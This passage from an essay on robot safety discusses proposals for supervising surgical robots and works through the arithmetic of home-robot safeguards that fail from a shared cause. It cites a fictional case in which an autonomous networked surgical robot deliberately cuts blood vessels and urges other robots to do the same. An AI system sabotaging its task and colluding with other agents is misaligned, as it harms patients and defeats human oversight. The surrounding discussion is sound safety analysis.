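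Jones and Bramstedt illustrate the danger with two fictional cases. In one, a highly automated robot overlooks a treatable cancer beside the place where it is operating. No surgeon is supervising it, and doctors find the much larger tumour six months later. In the other, a fully autonomous robot on the internet deliberately cuts major blood vessels during a hernia repair and encourages other robots to do the same, which could affect more than 50,000 patients. (Both writers declare ties to the drug company Roche, where Bramstedt works.)

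They give no probability for overlooked tumours or coordinated sabotage, but researchers could estimate how often a robot overlooks tumours by testing it on recordings of past operations and comparing it with surgeons. Overlooked tumours are therefore largely a matter for prevention rather than precaution. The probability of coordinated sabotage is much harder to estimate. Disconnecting robots from one another during surgery would make sabotage harder to spread, with little disadvantage when the surgeon is in the same room.

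It is less certain how much protection the surgeon provides. She may have several minutes to notice if the robot misses a visible tumour, but less than a second if it moves a blade towards an artery. In keyhole surgery, she and the robot may also rely on the same camera, so blood on the lens could obscure the view for both. Jones and Bramstedt want robots to tell the surgeon when they are uncertain, but a robot that classifies a tumour as healthy tissue with high confidence would not warn her.

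The requirement for a surgeon can also harm patients. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an emergency patient has a 2 per cent risk of dying if a surgeon supervises the robot, 5 per cent if the robot works alone, and 30 per cent without an operation. The requirement lowers her risk from 5 to 2 per cent if a surgeon is available, but raises it from 5 to 30 per cent if none can arrive in time. A proportionate version would need an exception for such cases, provided that adequate testing of the robot supported the 5 per cent figure.

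Jones and Bramstedt don't specify what evidence would end the "for now". They require developers to build ethics into the robot throughout its life before increasing its autonomy, but a hospital would find that hard to measure. For each kind of operation, a regulator could instead compare complication rates and count how often surgeons have to step in. If surgeons still had to prevent a serious injury in one operation out of fifty, full autonomy would be premature.

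King's College London's *AI powered surgical robots could transform surgery if regulatory gaps are closed* describes a paper that also supports keeping surgeons as the primary decision-makers. The issue is becoming more pressing, as Jacobs (2026) reports in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* that AI-trained robots have removed gallbladders without direct human intervention. These operations alone are not evidence that hospitals let the robots operate on patients unsupervised.

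### Three safeguards and their shared failures

Many combinations of safeguards in a home can fail together because they depend on the same component, just as one faulty camera can mislead both a surgeon and a robot that rely on it. There are still good reasons to combine a safe body, safe decisions and rules of conduct, since each handles risks that the others may not. A padded arm can soften a blow that nobody foresaw, but the robot needs a rule for how to respond when someone asks for a fourth glass of whisky, and a filter to slow its arm only when it is near someone's face.

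Three safeguards that each fail once in 100 dangerous situations would all fail together once in a million if their failures were unrelated. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three. If q is the failure rate of each safeguard and β the shared fraction, the probability that all three fail is about

βq + ((1 − β)q)³

With q = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the first term is 0.0005 and the second is less than 0.000001. All three safeguards therefore fail together in about one dangerous situation in 2,000, which is 500 times as often as without the shared cause. Two fully independent safeguards would both fail less often, in one dangerous situation in 10,000.

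Adding more safeguards of the same kind hardly helps. In 10,000 dangerous situations, two safeguards with this shared cause would both fail about 5.9 times, and three would all fail about 5.0 times. Adding a safeguard that the shared cause can't affect, and that also fails once in 100, would reduce those 5 failures in 10,000 situations to about one in 200,000. The designer therefore has to look for what could disable several safeguards at once.

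| Cause | Light, padded arm | Safety filter | Built-in rule about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt covers the only camera | Still softens a blow | Fails | Fails |
| The vision model labels a forearm as cloth | Still softens a blow | Works if it avoids every solid object except the plate | Fails |
| An update introduces a software error | Still softens a blow | May fail | May fail |
| The robot picks up a bread knife | Helps very little | Works if it tracks the blade and the person | Works if the robot recognises the danger |

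A second camera would help if one lens were dirty, but not if the model processing images from both cameras were mistaken. A touch sensor on the arm complements a camera better because it detects contact without having to identify a person, though it may react too late to a fast blow. The company could also run the filter on a separate computer and update it at a different time from the learned policy.

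The builders can also be a shared cause of failure. If one team chooses the padding, writes the filter, drafts the rules and designs the tests, a danger the team never thinks of may get past all four. Rules for builders can reduce this problem by requiring outside testers. For the kitchen robot, these should include older people and their carers, who may well think of trying it with a tea towel over one arm.
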